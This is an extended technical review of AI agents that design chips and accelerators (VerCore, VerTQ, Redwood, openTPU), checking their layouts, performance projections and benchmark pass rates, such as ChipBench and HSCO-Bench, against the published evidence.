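A square chip of this area is 2 mm on a side and has room for perhaps 150 connections along its edges. If each wire carried one bit per cycle, even the smallest model in the table would need about 350 wires, so the connections would have to run several times faster than the chip. The chip could therefore read at most a few million weights per token. The model could have more weights in total if, like K3, it used only a small part of them for each token. But the simplest explanation is that everything is in the SRAM and the model has fewer than half a million weights.

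The SRAM is also the least certain part of the layout. It holds 2.2 million bits, and a register built from standard cells holds one bit per cell, so the chip's 1.46 million standard cells cannot include it and K3 must have used separate memory blocks. The Nangate library contains only logic gates, so open-source projects often use placeholder memory blocks that have an estimated size and delay but no circuit inside. If K3 did the same, its area and timing results are partly estimates.

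Outsiders can probably settle these questions. Moonshot released a repository called nano-kpu under an open-source license. Diogenes / Oratis report that K3 wrote it and that Moonshot labels it a demonstration. If the repository contains the RTL, a reader can look up where the weights are. Anyone could also repeat the layout, since the tools and the library are free.

No production line uses the Nangate 45 nm library, so a layout in it cannot show the yield (the share of manufactured chips that work). Digital Citizen lists manufacturing variation, power delivery, heat and packaging among the factors that could change a real chip's performance. At 100 MHz, variation would probably be a minor problem, since each signal has 10 nanoseconds to arrive. Moonshot gives no power estimate, which is a more serious omission because people usually build small dedicated chips to save energy.

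### VerCore, a processor in 12 hours

*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes how Verkor's agent framework of the same name designed a processor called VerCore. An agent framework is software that gives a language model tools, memory and sub-agents during a long task. The framework turned 219 words of requirements into several finished layouts in 12 hours. VerCore runs programs for RISC-V, an instruction set (the list of basic commands a processor can carry out) that anyone may use for free.

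The requirements specify a five-stage pipeline, in which the processor fetches one instruction while decoding the previous one and executing the one before that. It can therefore finish almost one instruction per clock cycle. Verkor asked for an average of at most 1.5 cycles per instruction, a clock rate of 1.6 GHz, and the highest possible score on CoreMark, a benchmark for small processors.

The agent began with a design document, which sub-agents reviewed by tracing short instruction sequences through the pipeline one cycle at a time. The agent then wrote and tested each module. Finally, it ran whole programs on both the simulated processor and Spike, an established simulator of the RISC-V instruction set, and compared the register contents and all memory traffic.

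One of these comparisons exposed a typical bug. The third value that a test program stored should have gone into register x2, but VerCore wrote to x5. The agent converted the simulator's record of 403 signals into a table, searched it with a script it wrote, and traced the error to a jump. A pipeline fetches the instruction after a jump before the jump takes effect, so it has to discard that instruction. The design document specified this, but the code did not do it properly, so VerCore carried out an instruction that the jump should have skipped. The agent then fixed the code and ran the tests again.

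Spike is a strong check because neither Verkor nor the agent wrote it. However, it checks only whether the results are right, not how long they take, and only for the programs the agent tried. Krishna and colleagues name two of these programs, CoreMark and the checksum algorithm MD5. Their title calls VerCore "Linux-capable", but they describe no attempt to start Linux. VerCore's instruction set also lacks the atomic instructions (which read and change a memory location in one step) that the standard Linux kernel for RISC-V uses.

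Once the design worked, the agent tried to make it faster. It built complete layouts of several variants, some of which lost one cycle at each taken branch and others two. The one-cycle variant needs extra comparison logic in its slowest path, and only a layout could show whether this would slow the clock enough to outweigh the saved cycles. It did not, so the agent kept that variant. The agent also wrote a four-stage multiplier that reaches 2.57 GHz on its own. The most useful thing the project demonstrated may be that an agent can take several ideas to a finished layout before choosing one. This is expensive for a human team, which would normally have to choose early.

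VerCore reached 1.48 GHz, about 8% below the goal, before Verkor stopped the run at a token limit. Its CoreMark score of 3,261 is the clock rate estimated from the layout divided by the number of clock cycles that one pass through the benchmark takes in simulation, about 454,000. If the real clock rate were a quarter lower, the score would also be a quarter lower. Since ASAP7 is only a prediction, nobody can say how close 1.48 GHz is to the clock rate a real chip would reach.

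Another weak point is that VerCore contains no caches, the small fast memories that supply a processor with instructions and data. Under the requirements, the agent must assume that a cache responds half a cycle after it receives an address, which is 0.34 nanoseconds at 1.48 GHz. A real cache sometimes lacks the requested data (a cache miss), and the processor has to wait. The part of the design document that Krishna and colleagues print provides for waiting on multiplications and some loads, but not on cache misses.

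This matters for Verkor's comparison with Intel's Celeron SU2300, an old 1.2 GHz laptop processor with roughly the same CoreMark score. Intel's score came from a manufactured chip with real caches. Intel also made the SU2300 in a 45 nm process, the generation that the Nangate library imitates, so 100 MHz was not a demanding target for K3's chip.

The 12 hours do not include all the human work behind VerCore. Krishna and colleagues found that the requirements had to be very precise. Without the limit of 1.5 cycles per instruction, for example, the agent sometimes produced a processor that was much slower at branches. Verkor could only have learned this from earlier runs. The agent also draws on a proprietary knowledge base about chip design.

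The agent made some mistakes that a trained hardware engineer would be unlikely to make. It sometimes treated Verilog as if the lines ran one after another, and once concluded that fewer dependent lines of code would give a shorter path through the chip, although the number of lines is a poor guide to delay. When a version missed its timing target, the agent tried to deepen the whole pipeline before looking for a simpler cause. It eventually corrected these errors using the timing reports, but this took extra time and tokens.

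### Had the models seen it before?

Many RISC-V processors are public, and the five-stage pipeline is the standard example in textbooks. After Verkor presented VerCore, some people in the industry objected that the models behind Design Conductor might have seen such processors in training. Krishna and colleagues call the objection "specious" in a footnote to their second report, without giving a reason.

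The agent may have relied on designs in its training data. That may not matter to a company that needs a small processor, since VerCore works equally well either way. But it matters for predicting what the agent can do next, because success on a familiar design is weak evidence of success on an unfamiliar one. There is some support for this concern in Verkor's first report, where Krishna and colleagues remark that the agent's preferred variant "essentially re-discovered" the slowest path of the original MIPS processor, a 1980s design that many courses still teach. Training data drawn from much of the internet almost certainly includes descriptions of it.

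However, the agent did not simply copy a finished core. It seems to have known the textbook material well but still had to work out the details. A copied core would not have had the jump bug or the slow first versions of the circuits that pass results between pipeline stages. The layout work also depended on reports about this particular design, which could not have been in the training data.

Comparing VerCore's code with that of public cores would show how much of it is borrowed. Krishna and colleagues promised to publish the RTL and the scripts needed to rebuild the layout, and Kundu reported in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* that Verkor planned to do so within the month.

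An older project largely avoids the problem because its method did not rely on existing designs. *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023) describes software that derived a RISC-V processor from examples of inputs and correct outputs in under five hours. The processor ran Linux and a standard set of test programs, and was about as fast as Intel's 80486SX. As far as its makers know, Verkor's agent was the first to take a complete processor from a specification to a layout file autonomously, but the 2023 software had already generated a working processor.

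The same objection applies to other showcases. *Micius-Flash* (2026), a November report on a small model for engineering work, presents a circuit that uses the Sobel method to find edges in a stream of grayscale pixels. The first layout failed its timing check after routing because some paths had too much logic and wire, and the model then reworked the design until it passed. This shows that the model can use feedback from layout tools. But Sobel filters are a common student exercise, so the circuit shows little about the model's ability to design something new.

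### VerTQ and its two sizes

Verkor chose a much less familiar task for its second report. When a language model generates text, each of its layers stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token. Attention compares the current token with all the keys and takes a weighted average of the values. For long texts, this record, called the KV cache, can take up more memory than the model. TurboQuant shrinks the cache by a factor of 4.3, and Verkor's design, VerTQ, computes attention directly on the compressed numbers, which also reduces memory traffic. Verkor intends VerTQ for cars, drones and robots. According to Krishna and colleagues, no other hardware for TurboQuant existed when they built it. The method's mathematics had been public since 2025, so the models' training data may have included it, but could not have included a finished circuit to copy.

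The prompt is about a page long. It suggests a structure as "current thinking", without requiring it, in which a block in front of the memory compresses and decompresses the cache and computes attention for one new token at a time. It specifies the FPGA model, the 125 MHz clock, the precision and the language model for the demonstration, Qwen3-4B. Verkor also supplied the TurboQuant papers and an existing software version, which served as the reference model. Over the next 80 hours, the agent chose an architecture, wrote and tested the modules, fitted the design to the FPGA, and connected the simulated circuit to vLLM.

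The report's summary lists 5,129 floating-point units alongside a design that runs at 125 MHz on the FPGA, but the two figures probably belong to different versions. The version with 5,129 units has eight attention decoders and needs about 1.9 million lookup tables. The whole FPGA has about 1.73 million, and the published layout occupies only three of its four dies. A version with one decoder needs 500,619 and would fit easily. The larger version's resource figures are also rounded, and they include hardly more registers than the smaller version's, which is strange for a design with seven more decoders. The 125 MHz result is therefore most likely for the single-decoder version, and the larger version is most likely an extrapolation.

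The chip area is also an estimate, at 2 mm² with one decoder and 5.7 mm² with eight in TSMC's 16-nanometer process. Krishna and colleagues show standard-cell layouts for VerCore and the encryption circuit but not for VerTQ, so the FPGA fit is the only physical evidence for VerTQ.

Even that fit covers only VerTQ. The prompt included an instruction to work "out of context", a mode in which the FPGA software places and routes a block without connecting it to the pins. This is a sensible way to develop one part of a system. On a board, the FPGA would also need a memory controller and a link to the main processor, which take up space and can make it harder to meet timing requirements.

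### A short context and a simulated memory

The 36-layer simulation of Qwen3-4B stopped at a context of 64 tokens, so it did not test the much larger KV caches that longer contexts require. Qwen3-4B stores about 147,000 bytes per token at 16 bits. After compression, 64 tokens take up about 2.2 million bytes, and 32,000 tokens would take up about 1.1 billion. A cache of that size has to be stored in DRAM, the large external memory for which Verkor designed VerTQ. DRAM returns data after varying delays and pauses regularly to refresh its contents. The prompt, however, has the simulated host exchange data with VerTQ through simulated SRAM, which does not have these varying delays or refresh pauses, and Krishna and colleagues describe no DRAM model. It is therefore unknown whether VerTQ can supply its decoder with data fast enough from real memory, although its main purpose is to reduce memory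 traffic.

The short context may also have left VerTQ's 240-cycle pipeline partly empty. If the data of one earlier token enter on each cycle, 64 tokens fill only about a quarter of it. A longer context would keep all stages busy at once for thousands of cycles, and faults in the logic that starts, stops and drains a pipeline often appear only under such a load. The agent may have tested single modules for these faults, but the 36-layer simulation was the only test on real model data that Krishna and colleagues describe.

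That simulation was still worthwhile, because small numerical errors can build up over 36 layers. Tracing them accounted for much of the cost of debugging VerTQ. The agent fixed the inaccurate exponential unit by switching to a fifth-degree polynomial. A short calculation shows why the degree matters. Circuits of this kind usually reduce the problem to computing e⁻ˣ for *x* between 0 and 0.69, and the standard series for it is

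e⁻ˣ ≈ 1 − x + x²/2 − x³/6 + x⁴/24 − x⁵/120

At the upper end of the range, stopping after the fourth-degree term gives a relative error of about 0.24%. Adding the fifth-degree term cuts this to 0.03%. Rounding to a 16-bit number causes an error of up to 0.05%, so five is the lowest degree at which the polynomial is not the larger source of error. Krishna and colleagues do not give the degree of the faulty polynomial, but it was lower. The original fault occurred only for some inputs, so a test with a few typical values could easily have missed it.

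### What the work cost, and how much people steered it

Krishna and colleagues compare the token cost and running time of their designs with those of VerCore, but they do not give the cost in dollars. The hours in the table are calculated from VerCore's 12 hours.

| Design | Token cost (VerCore = 1) | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| VerCore, a complete processor | 1 | 12 hours |
| Adder for 32-bit numbers | 2.1 | 9 hours |
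| Addition to an existing network switch | 0.8 | 4 hours |
| Encryption circuit | 4 | 48 hours |
| VerTQ | 12 | 80 hours |

The adder occupies just 437 lookup tables, yet it cost twice as much as the entire VerCore processor. The agent tried many layout software settings to reach a very high clock rate of 896 MHz, but most of the effort went into the 918,000 test cases. The comparison is rough because Verkor rebuilt the framework and switched to newer models between the two designs. Still, a commercial processor can fail in far more states than an adder, which suggests that VerCore was tested much less thoroughly than one.

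Verkor printed its prompts, which help separate the agent's ideas from its users'. For example, the encryption circuit's FPGA and ASAP7 versions differ because the users warned in the prompt that the FPGA structure would be too slow in ASAP7 and told the agent to pipeline the relevant part deeply. The agent's contribution was to carry this out in a 60-stage pipeline. The prompt for the network switch goes further and specifies the packet format, the number of buffers and the order in which results leave the switch. VerTQ's prompt left much more open, so VerTQ is the best evidence that the newer agent can make architectural decisions.

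The new version has its own weaknesses. When asked how many floating-point units a design contained, it sometimes spent 20 minutes rereading all the code to confirm an answer it already had. It proposed elaborate RTL changes for problems that a small edit to a layout script would have solved, and it set clock targets that were too high. Krishna and colleagues also found that human review had become the main bottleneck. An agent that produces a large design in 80 hours saves less time than it seems to if experts then need weeks to understand it. The team knows of only one remedy, which is for the designers to think through the limits on power, speed and area before the agent starts.

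VerTQ's prompt left the connection to a physical FPGA for later, and the May 2026 report describes no run on a board. Kundu reported that Verkor planned to show an FPGA version of VerCore at the Design Automation Conference in July. Even in *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a project built around board runs, agents extending a simple RISC-V processor logged 115 simulations and 40 FPGA layouts but only 4 runs on the board.

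## Designs running on reconfigurable chips

*Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure*, a survey from November 2026, describes Verkor's VerTQ as the most direct example of agents designing hardware for AI. The survey also finds that hardly anyone has tested such methods on the arithmetic units and memory systems of AI chips. At the time of Verkor's report, VerTQ had only been simulated and shown to fit on an FPGA. Two other designs have since generated text on physical boards. Architect Labs, a start-up in Palo Alto, announced an accelerator called Redwood in August 2026, and openTPU followed in October with design files that anyone can inspect.

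### Two architects and a specification

Redwood is designed for robots, drones and other devices that run a language model for one user at a time on little power. According to the company's paper, *Redwood* (2026), two human architects wrote a high-level specification, and an AI system took under two weeks to produce everything below it, including a performance model (which estimates a design's speed before the RTL exists), the RTL, test environments, formal proofs, firmware and kernels. A Chinese translation of the paper, in 凤凰网's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款* (2026), gives a slightly longer timeline for the language model. A small configuration called Redwood Nano reached an AMD Versal FPGA within the two weeks, and the open model Qwen3-0.6B started running on it in the third week.

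The specification recorded the workload and the constraints on the architecture. It probably also set the chip's main structure, because Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* (2026), about a later processor, describes Redwood as a case where the AI was "given an architecture". Within that structure, the system generated several versions of some blocks, with different control logic and data paths, and compared their area and timing, according to Darth Sahara's *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT.

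The paper's condition of "no human intervention below the specification" still allows considerable human influence. An architect who dislikes a result can change the specification and have the system rebuild the design. Architect Labs says this takes less than 48 hours, though its press release excludes tests of the whole chip, which take as long as the commercial tools need. If the architects made ten such revisions, they could have supplied most of the important corrections without anyone touching the RTL. The number of revisions, and what each one changed, would be better evidence of the AI's independence than the two-week figure.

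The two weeks also exclude the work of building the AI system. According to The Next Web's *Architect Labs raises $24M to let any company design its own AI*, the company has about 18 staff, who by its own count have taken more than 80 production chips to tape-out, so they know what a specification must include.

Architect Labs reports that its verification covered over 95% of the code and listed behaviors in every block, using commercial tools, its own formal engine and tests on the FPGA. It also reports that the first RTL it moved from simulation to the board contained no bugs. That would be impressive for a design of this size, since a first board run usually exposes something the simulations missed. The release doesn't give the length of the board run or the range of programs tested, both of which affect how impressive the result is. It also doesn't mention publishing the RTL or the specification,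 so outsiders can't look for bugs themselves.

### How Redwood produces a token

Redwood is a grid of identical tiles. Each tile has a small RISC-V control core, an engine for matrix arithmetic, a vector engine for the operations between multiplications, and 512 KB of local memory.

When a multiplication starts, the control core receives a function call, writes a list of tasks for a separate task manager, and can then idle until the work finishes. Copy engines move weights from external DRAM into three banks of on-chip memory at the edges of the grid, and from there into the tiles. The matrix engine multiplies the weights by the token's numbers and passes the results directly to the vector engine, without going through memory. The task managers and copy engines exchange short messages when a tile is ready for more data, so the control cores don't have to coordinate each transfer.

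Much of the intended energy saving comes from separating control from arithmetic within each tile. The control part can run at a lower clock rate than the arithmetic part, and in some cases it can switch off during a kernel.

The arrangement still needs external memory. Qwen3-0.6B has about 0.6 billion weights, which take up 300 MB even at 4 bits each, enough to fill the local memory of about 570 tiles. A small configuration therefore has to fetch almost all the weights from DRAM again for every token, and any estimate of Redwood's speed as a manufactured chip has to account for that traffic.

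### A measured board and a projected chip

Nobody has manufactured Redwood, which Architect Labs calls the first fully AI-designed AI chip. Some coverage went further than the company did. DAIR.AI's summary of *Redwood* lists the performance comparison under "Measured silicon numbers", and the article in 凤凰网 translates "production-worthy" as 量产型, roughly "mass-production type". Peddie, in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, more accurately describes the project as "a prototype and a projection".

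The comparison is with Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices. Redwood supposedly has 1.75 times its throughput at 1.9 times lower power, which makes 3.4 times the performance per watt. Only the Jetson's side of this is a measurement, as Buntz (2026), in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano*, points out. Darth Sahara gives the underlying figures for Qwen3-0.6B:

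| Hardware | Clock | Tokens a second | Power | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Nano on the FPGA | 250 MHz | 12.1 | not given | measured |
| Redwood in Samsung's 8 nm process | not given | 49 | 1.335 W | projected |
| Jetson Orin Nano | 1,020 MHz | 28 | 2.59 W | measured |

The multiplication is correct. The rounded figures, 1.75 and 1.9, give about 3.3, and the unrounded power ratio of 1.94 gives 3.4. On existing hardware, though, Redwood runs at less than half the Jetson's speed.

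The projected 49 tokens a second has a simple likely origin. If the board's speed rises in proportion to the clock, from 250 MHz to the Jetson's 1,020 MHz, the result is

12.1 × 1,020 / 250 ≈ 49.4

The match is close enough that Architect Labs probably did scale the speed this way. The press release names the 8 nm process and says that measurements on the FPGA calibrated the projection. It doesn't state the finished chip's clock rate, memory system or level of circuit activity, all of which matter to the projection.

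The clock rate is perhaps the easiest of them to believe, since 1,020 MHz is not extreme for an 8 nm process. But only a completed layout that closes timing can confirm it, and in September physical design was still the project's next stage. Redwood was behind VerCore and K3's small chip only in this respect, since both of those have layouts.

Memory is a bigger problem for the projection, because a faster accelerator clock does not speed up DRAM. A token takes 82.6 milliseconds on the board. If the arithmetic units spend part of that time waiting for DRAM, and the waits are just as long on the finished chip, only the rest of the time shrinks by the factor of 4.08.

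| Share of the board's time spent waiting for memory | Tokens a second at 1,020 MHz | Speed relative to the Jetson |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4 | 1.76 |
| 10% | 37.7 | 1.35 |
| 20% | 30.6 | 1.09 |
| 30% | 25.7 | 0.92 |

The advantage disappears at about 25%. The finished chip could have better memory than the board, which would shorten the waits for data. At 8 bits per weight, 49 tokens a second requires about 29 billion bytes a second, which the kind of memory the Jetson uses can deliver. The projected speed is therefore feasible, but it doesn't follow from the board's speed and a ratio of clock rates.

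The power estimate needs even more assumptions. Apart from leakage, the power of a digital circuit is roughly

power ≈ activity × capacitance × voltage² × clock rate

Activity is the share of the circuit's signals that switch in a typical cycle. The board can help estimate it by showing how busy each unit is while a real model runs. Capacitance depends on the gates and the length of the wires between them, which designers know accurately only after layout. Switching power rises with the square of the voltage, so going from 0.7 to 0.8 volts adds 31%. The board's own power consumption is a poor substitute for this estimate because most of it goes into the FPGA's switchable wiring, which the finished chip won't have.

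It is also unclear what the 1.335 watts include. Low-power DRAM uses very roughly 5 picojoules per bit delivered. At 49 tokens a second, that is about 0.6 watts for 4-bit weights and 1.2 watts for 8-bit weights, which would leave little or nothing for the accelerator, so the estimate probably covers the chip without its memory. The Jetson's 2.59 watts probably also cover only part of the hardware, because the module's lowest power setting is 7 watts. Comparing the two processors this way can be fair if both figures leave out the same parts. The saving for a whole robot would be smaller, because memory draws power in both systems.

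### How fast a Jetson can go

The measured side of the comparison is also worth checking. NVIDIA publishes speeds for several language models on the Jetson Orin Nano Super, the faster version of the module, with a top GPU clock of 1,020 MHz. Multiplying each speed by the model's size gives the number of weights the Jetson processes per second.

| Model on the Jetson | Weights | Tokens a second | Weights processed per second |
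|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0 billion | 19.1 | 154 billion |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 billion | 43.1 | 138 billion |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.6 billion | 35.0 | 91 billion |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Redwood's baseline | 0.6 billion | 28 | 17 billion |

In Nvidia's tests, a model five times the size of Qwen3-0.6B ran 1.5 times as fast. Weight precision explains part of the gap. According to Nvidia, the Super's memory delivers 102 billion bytes a second, so reading 138 billion weights a second leaves at most 5.9 bits for each. Nvidia must have compressed the weights to about 4 bits. If Architect Labs ran Qwen on the Jetson with 16-bit weights, the baseline read 34 billion bytes a second, a third of the memory's maximum. With 4-bit weights, it would have read about a twelfth of that maximum.

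A baseline that leaves two-thirds of the memory bandwidth unused probably has room for improvement, even though small models tend to use a GPU poorly because each kernel takes time to start and has little to do. Redwood multiplies integers, so its weights have probably been compressed to 8 bits or fewer. At 8 bits, a Jetson using half its memory bandwidth would produce 85 tokens a second, well above the 49 projected for Redwood.

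The choice of software alone can make a large difference to measured speed. The start-up Apex Compute, which sells a Kintex-7 FPGA board carrying its own accelerator, compared this existing hardware with a Jetson running Gemma 3 1B. It used llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on small computers, and reports about 8 tokens a second for the Jetson's GPU alone. Nvidia lists 21.5 tokens a second for the larger Gemma 2 2B, even on the original Orin Nano, so a Jetson's measured speed evidently depends on who sets it up.

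Redwood's speed advantage may also disappear before anyone can buy the chip. Nvidia announced the Jetson Orin Nano 2 in the same week as Redwood and plans to release it in the first half of 2027. It is supposed to double the Super's inference performance and, according to The Robot Report, use 40% less power for the same performance in its 15-watt mode. If both claims held for this test, the new Jetson would generate 56 tokens a second and use 56 millijoules per token. Redwood's projected 27 millijoules per token would still be about half that. The saving could matter for a battery-powered device, and it is a more realistic target than beating Nvidia on speed.

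### Qwen's contribution to the next Redwood

*Redwood* states in its abstract that Qwen, running on Redwood, "helped design next-generation Redwood", and presents this as an early step toward recursive self-improvement. Architect Labs connected the Qwen model on the FPGA to its design system, so that the system could send it requests as it would to a cloud model. The company then used Qwen to look for improvements to the operations Qwen itself was running. Darth Sahara reports that this found several possible improvements to timing and kernels, and says the experiment is much narrower than what people usually mean by self-improving AI.

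The hardware contributed little to these improvements. Apart from rounding differences, Qwen produces the same output on Redwood as on any other computer, so running it on a laptop would have yielded the same improvements. Running the model on the FPGA saved the cost of another machine but didn't save time. At 12.1 tokens a second, a 1,000-token suggestion takes 83 seconds, and a full day yields about a million tokens.

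Qwen3-0.6B, the model with a published speed, is also tiny by 2026 standards. If Architect Labs used that model, most of the engineering judgment presumably came from the surrounding system, which had stronger tools for deciding which suggestions worked. Comparing the designs produced by running the search with and without Qwen's suggestions would help show how much the model contributed. The company gives neither this comparison nor a figure for how much faster the improvements made Redwood.

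### openTPU on an older FPGA

openTPU, from October 2026, comes with its RTL, instruction set, simulator and compiler. It runs on a card with a Kintex-7, an FPGA family from the early 2010s, and reaches 82.1 tokens a second with a model of 230 million 4-bit weights. It has no connection with an older project named OpenTPU, a Python simulation of Google's AI chip that Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *An open hardware TPU on your desk* (2026) describes porting.

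Anyone can check whether that speed is plausible without owning the card. At half a byte each, the weights take up 115 million bytes. The largest Kintex-7 has only about 4 million bytes of block memory, so the accelerator has to read nearly all of the weights from external memory for each token:

230 million × 0.5 bytes × 82.1 per second ≈ 9.4 billion bytes per second

Many Kintex-7 boards have DDR3 memory that transfers 64 bits at a time, 1,600 million times a second, or 12.8 billion bytes a second. On such a board, openTPU would be using 74% of that bandwidth. The true share is probably a little higher, because 4-bit formats usually store a scale factor for each small group of weights. One 16-bit factor for every 32 weights would raise the traffic to 10.6 billion bytes a second, or 83%. That is high but believable, since human engineers have built language-model accelerators on small FPGAs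 that use more than 90% of the available bandwidth. With 32-bit memory, the limit would be 6.4 billion bytes a second, and the reported speed would be impossible unless the model skips some of its weights.

The arithmetic is much less demanding. Running the model takes about 19 billion multiply-and-add operations a second, which 95 multipliers could supply at 200 MHz. Even the smallest Kintex-7 has more than twice that many. A design that reaches this speed has therefore mainly solved the problem of supplying data from memory fast enough, which was the part of VerTQ that Verkor's simulation left out.

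openTPU processes 19 billion weights a second, while Redwood Nano, at 12.1 tokens a second, processes about 7 billion on a much newer FPGA. The comparison is unfair to Redwood if its weights have 8 bits, and Architect Labs may have sized the Nano configuration for low power rather than speed. Even so, 12.1 tokens a second is a modest result for an FPGA. openTPU is also slightly faster than Architect Labs' Jetson baseline, which processes 17 billion weights a second. This is another reason to suspect that the baseline was slow.

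None of this shows how openTPU's human author and the AI divided the work. The same RTL could come from an agent that received one sentence of instructions or from one that an engineer corrected every hour. The prompts and the order of changes would show which happened, as Verkor's printed prompts did for its encryption circuit. The open files do let anyone with the right card test the hardware by loading the design, counting tokens and comparing the output with the simulator's, regardless of who chose the architecture.

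### From a board to a chip

A board can test far more than a simulator can. Redwood Nano takes almost 21 million clock cycles to produce each token. A software simulator running at 1,000 cycles a second, a reasonable speed for a large design, would need nearly six hours per token. The board produces 64 tokens, the length of VerTQ's longest full simulation, in about five seconds, and over 43,000 in an hour. Rare faults therefore have many more chances to show up.

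Running on a board also tests parts that designers tend to simplify in simulation. The design has to cope with the irregular delays of real DRAM, the firmware has to start the tiles in the right order, and the compiled kernels have to fit in the available memory. Architect Labs showed Redwood running models live at the Design Automation Conference, which is good evidence that these parts work together.

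Readable text is a weaker test of the arithmetic, because a language model can still write fluent sentences when the arithmetic contains small errors. A better check would be to compare the scores that the accelerator assigns to every possible next token with those from a trusted program, especially after several thousand tokens of context.

The results also apply only to the configuration on the board. Architect Labs says that Redwood can be scaled up to a much larger chip for data centers, but more tiles mean more traffic on the network between them and more ways for messages to block one another. The company reports that Redwood Nano runs models with several billion weights. Its speed with Qwen3-0.6B implies that a 3-billion-weight model would produce about 2.4 tokens a second, which is too slow for the real-time uses Redwood is designed for.

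For Frostbite, a later Architect Labs processor, the agents wrote a 141-page description of the planned architecture. The team deleted it after the first RTL because many of the numbers were well off. Redwood's projection should be more reliable because it starts from working RTL. But it was made before a layout, and it is further from a measured chip than the word "calibrated" might suggest.

AI-assisted circuits have been manufactured before. *AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* (2026) presents a case study of an encryption accelerator in deployed silicon. It also cites an earlier project, Chip-Chat, in which people and a language model together designed a microcontroller that went to tape-out in a 130 nm process. Both are much easier to manufacture than a large AI accelerator at 8 nm.

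In June, Architect Labs expected to tape out AI-generated designs before the end of 2026, and it now plans to make Redwood in one of TSMC's processes. A working chip would finally provide measurements of Redwood's clock rate and power consumption. But it would not directly test the published comparison with the Jetson, which assumes Samsung's 8 nm process. If TSMC's process is newer, some of the improvement over the Jetson will come from the process, and Architect Labs would have to separate that from the design's contribution.

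## Checking a generated circuit: benchmarks, tests and proofs

Redwood, VerTQ and K3's small chip are successes that their makers chose to publish, and outsiders don't know how many other designs the same systems attempted. If an agent completes a certain kind of chip one time in ten, a company that tries 20 such projects has an 88% chance of finishing at least one, and outsiders couldn't tell from that chip how often the agent fails. Benchmarks avoid this problem because they set the tasks in advance and count the failures. The results show how often a model gets hardware right, though usually on much smaller designs than these three.

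### Pass rates on small circuits

Models can solve nearly all the tasks in the older benchmarks. *LLM-based Hardware Development with Hierarchical IRs and End-to-End Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) reports that GPT-5 solved 146 of the 156 short Verilog tasks in VerilogEval within five attempts. Seven of the tasks are faulty, so a designer who followed every description correctly might still pass only 149, or 95.5%. A similar benchmark, HLS-Eval, covers high-level synthesis (HLS), in which software turns C-like code into RTL. According to *Benchmarking Agentic HLS Design Tasks With HLS-Eval* (2026), the open model gpt-oss-120b passed over 90% of the benchmark's tasks on the first attempt and all of them within ten.

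*ChipBench* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 44 harder modules, including parts of open-source processors. The modules average 62 lines of Verilog, but they need about 14 times as many logic cells as VerilogEval's. The test harness runs each generated circuit beside a correct one and compares their outputs for hand-picked edge cases and over 1,000 random inputs. Yu and colleagues also asked the AI models to write a Python reference model of each module. The table gives the results for Claude 4.5 Opus, which tied for the highest Verilog score among single models. In the ten-attempt results, a task counts as solved if at least one attempt is correct.

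| Modules | Number | Verilog, first attempt | Verilog, ten attempts | Python reference, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contained | 29 | 37% | 50% | 47% |
| Built from sub-modules | 6 | 33% | 50% | 0% |
| Processor parts | 9 | 22% | 22% | 0% |

No model solved more than two of the nine processor parts. With so few tasks, a score of two is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 6% to 55%. Extra attempts didn't help Opus on these parts, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, solved one. Since a much weaker model scored almost as well, the remaining tasks may be hard for reasons that have little to do with skill in Verilog, such as a description that leaves out a timing detail. A circuit also fails if it gives the right answer one clock cycle late.

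This helps explain how Verkor's agent could design a whole processor when other models failed on small parts of one. The agent chose VerCore's internal structure, so it didn't have to match somebody else's pipeline timing. It could also run simulations and correct its mistakes, while most of the models in ChipBench had to answer without any feedback. MAGE, an agent framework that debugs its own code, got the benchmark's highest score, 37%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and an agent from late 2026 would probably score far higher.

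A few scores look like measurement errors. In 89 further tasks, the models had to repair a bug that Yu and colleagues had planted in a correct module. Opus repaired 47% on the first attempt and Claude 4.5 Haiku 35%, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a stronger model than Haiku, repaired under 3%. Perhaps the test harness could not parse Sonnet's answers.

In the repair tasks, giving the models a recording of the circuit's signals improved the results in 8 comparisons and worsened them in 13. Verkor's agent benefited much more from such a recording because it could search the signals with a script.

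### From a program to a working FPGA

*HSCO-Bench* (Tsai, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) sets a task closer to the showcases. An agent receives a C program, such as a small image classifier, that runs on a simple RISC-V processor. It has to find the slow parts, design an accelerator for them using HLS, connect the accelerator to the processor, and change the program to use it. The system then runs on a physical FPGA, where its output must match the original program's within a tolerance. Five models each tried ten programs in the same simple agent framework.

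| Model | Passes out of 10 | At least twice as fast | Average speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 | 5 | 2.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 3 | 1.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The averages count each failure as a speedup of 1. The only passing systems from Gemini and MiniMax, and one of GPT-5.4's five, added no hardware and left the speed unchanged. They passed the correctness check because a program that still runs entirely on the processor gives the right output. The column for systems at least twice as fast is therefore a better measure of success than the pass rate.

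The baseline is also easy to beat, since almost any working matrix multiplier is faster than a simple processor at neural network arithmetic. GPT-5.4 achieved the largest speedup, 16.2 times, on the text half of a model that matches images with captions. Tsai and colleagues told the agents to make the programs as fast as the FPGA's resources allowed, but even the largest successful design used only about 37% of the FPGA. Opus usually built a small multiplier and had software feed it one tile at a time, and these transfers take time. GPT-5.4 tended to build large accelerators, which were faster when they worked.

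Many failures occurred where parts of the system had to fit together. Gemini often did not update the number that identifies a new device to the system. MiniMax left out the registers the processor uses to control an accelerator, and GPT-5.4 had trouble with memory transfers. Opus's failures came late, when a program hung or returned wrong numbers on the FPGA. A showcase that reports only the finished design omits these failures.

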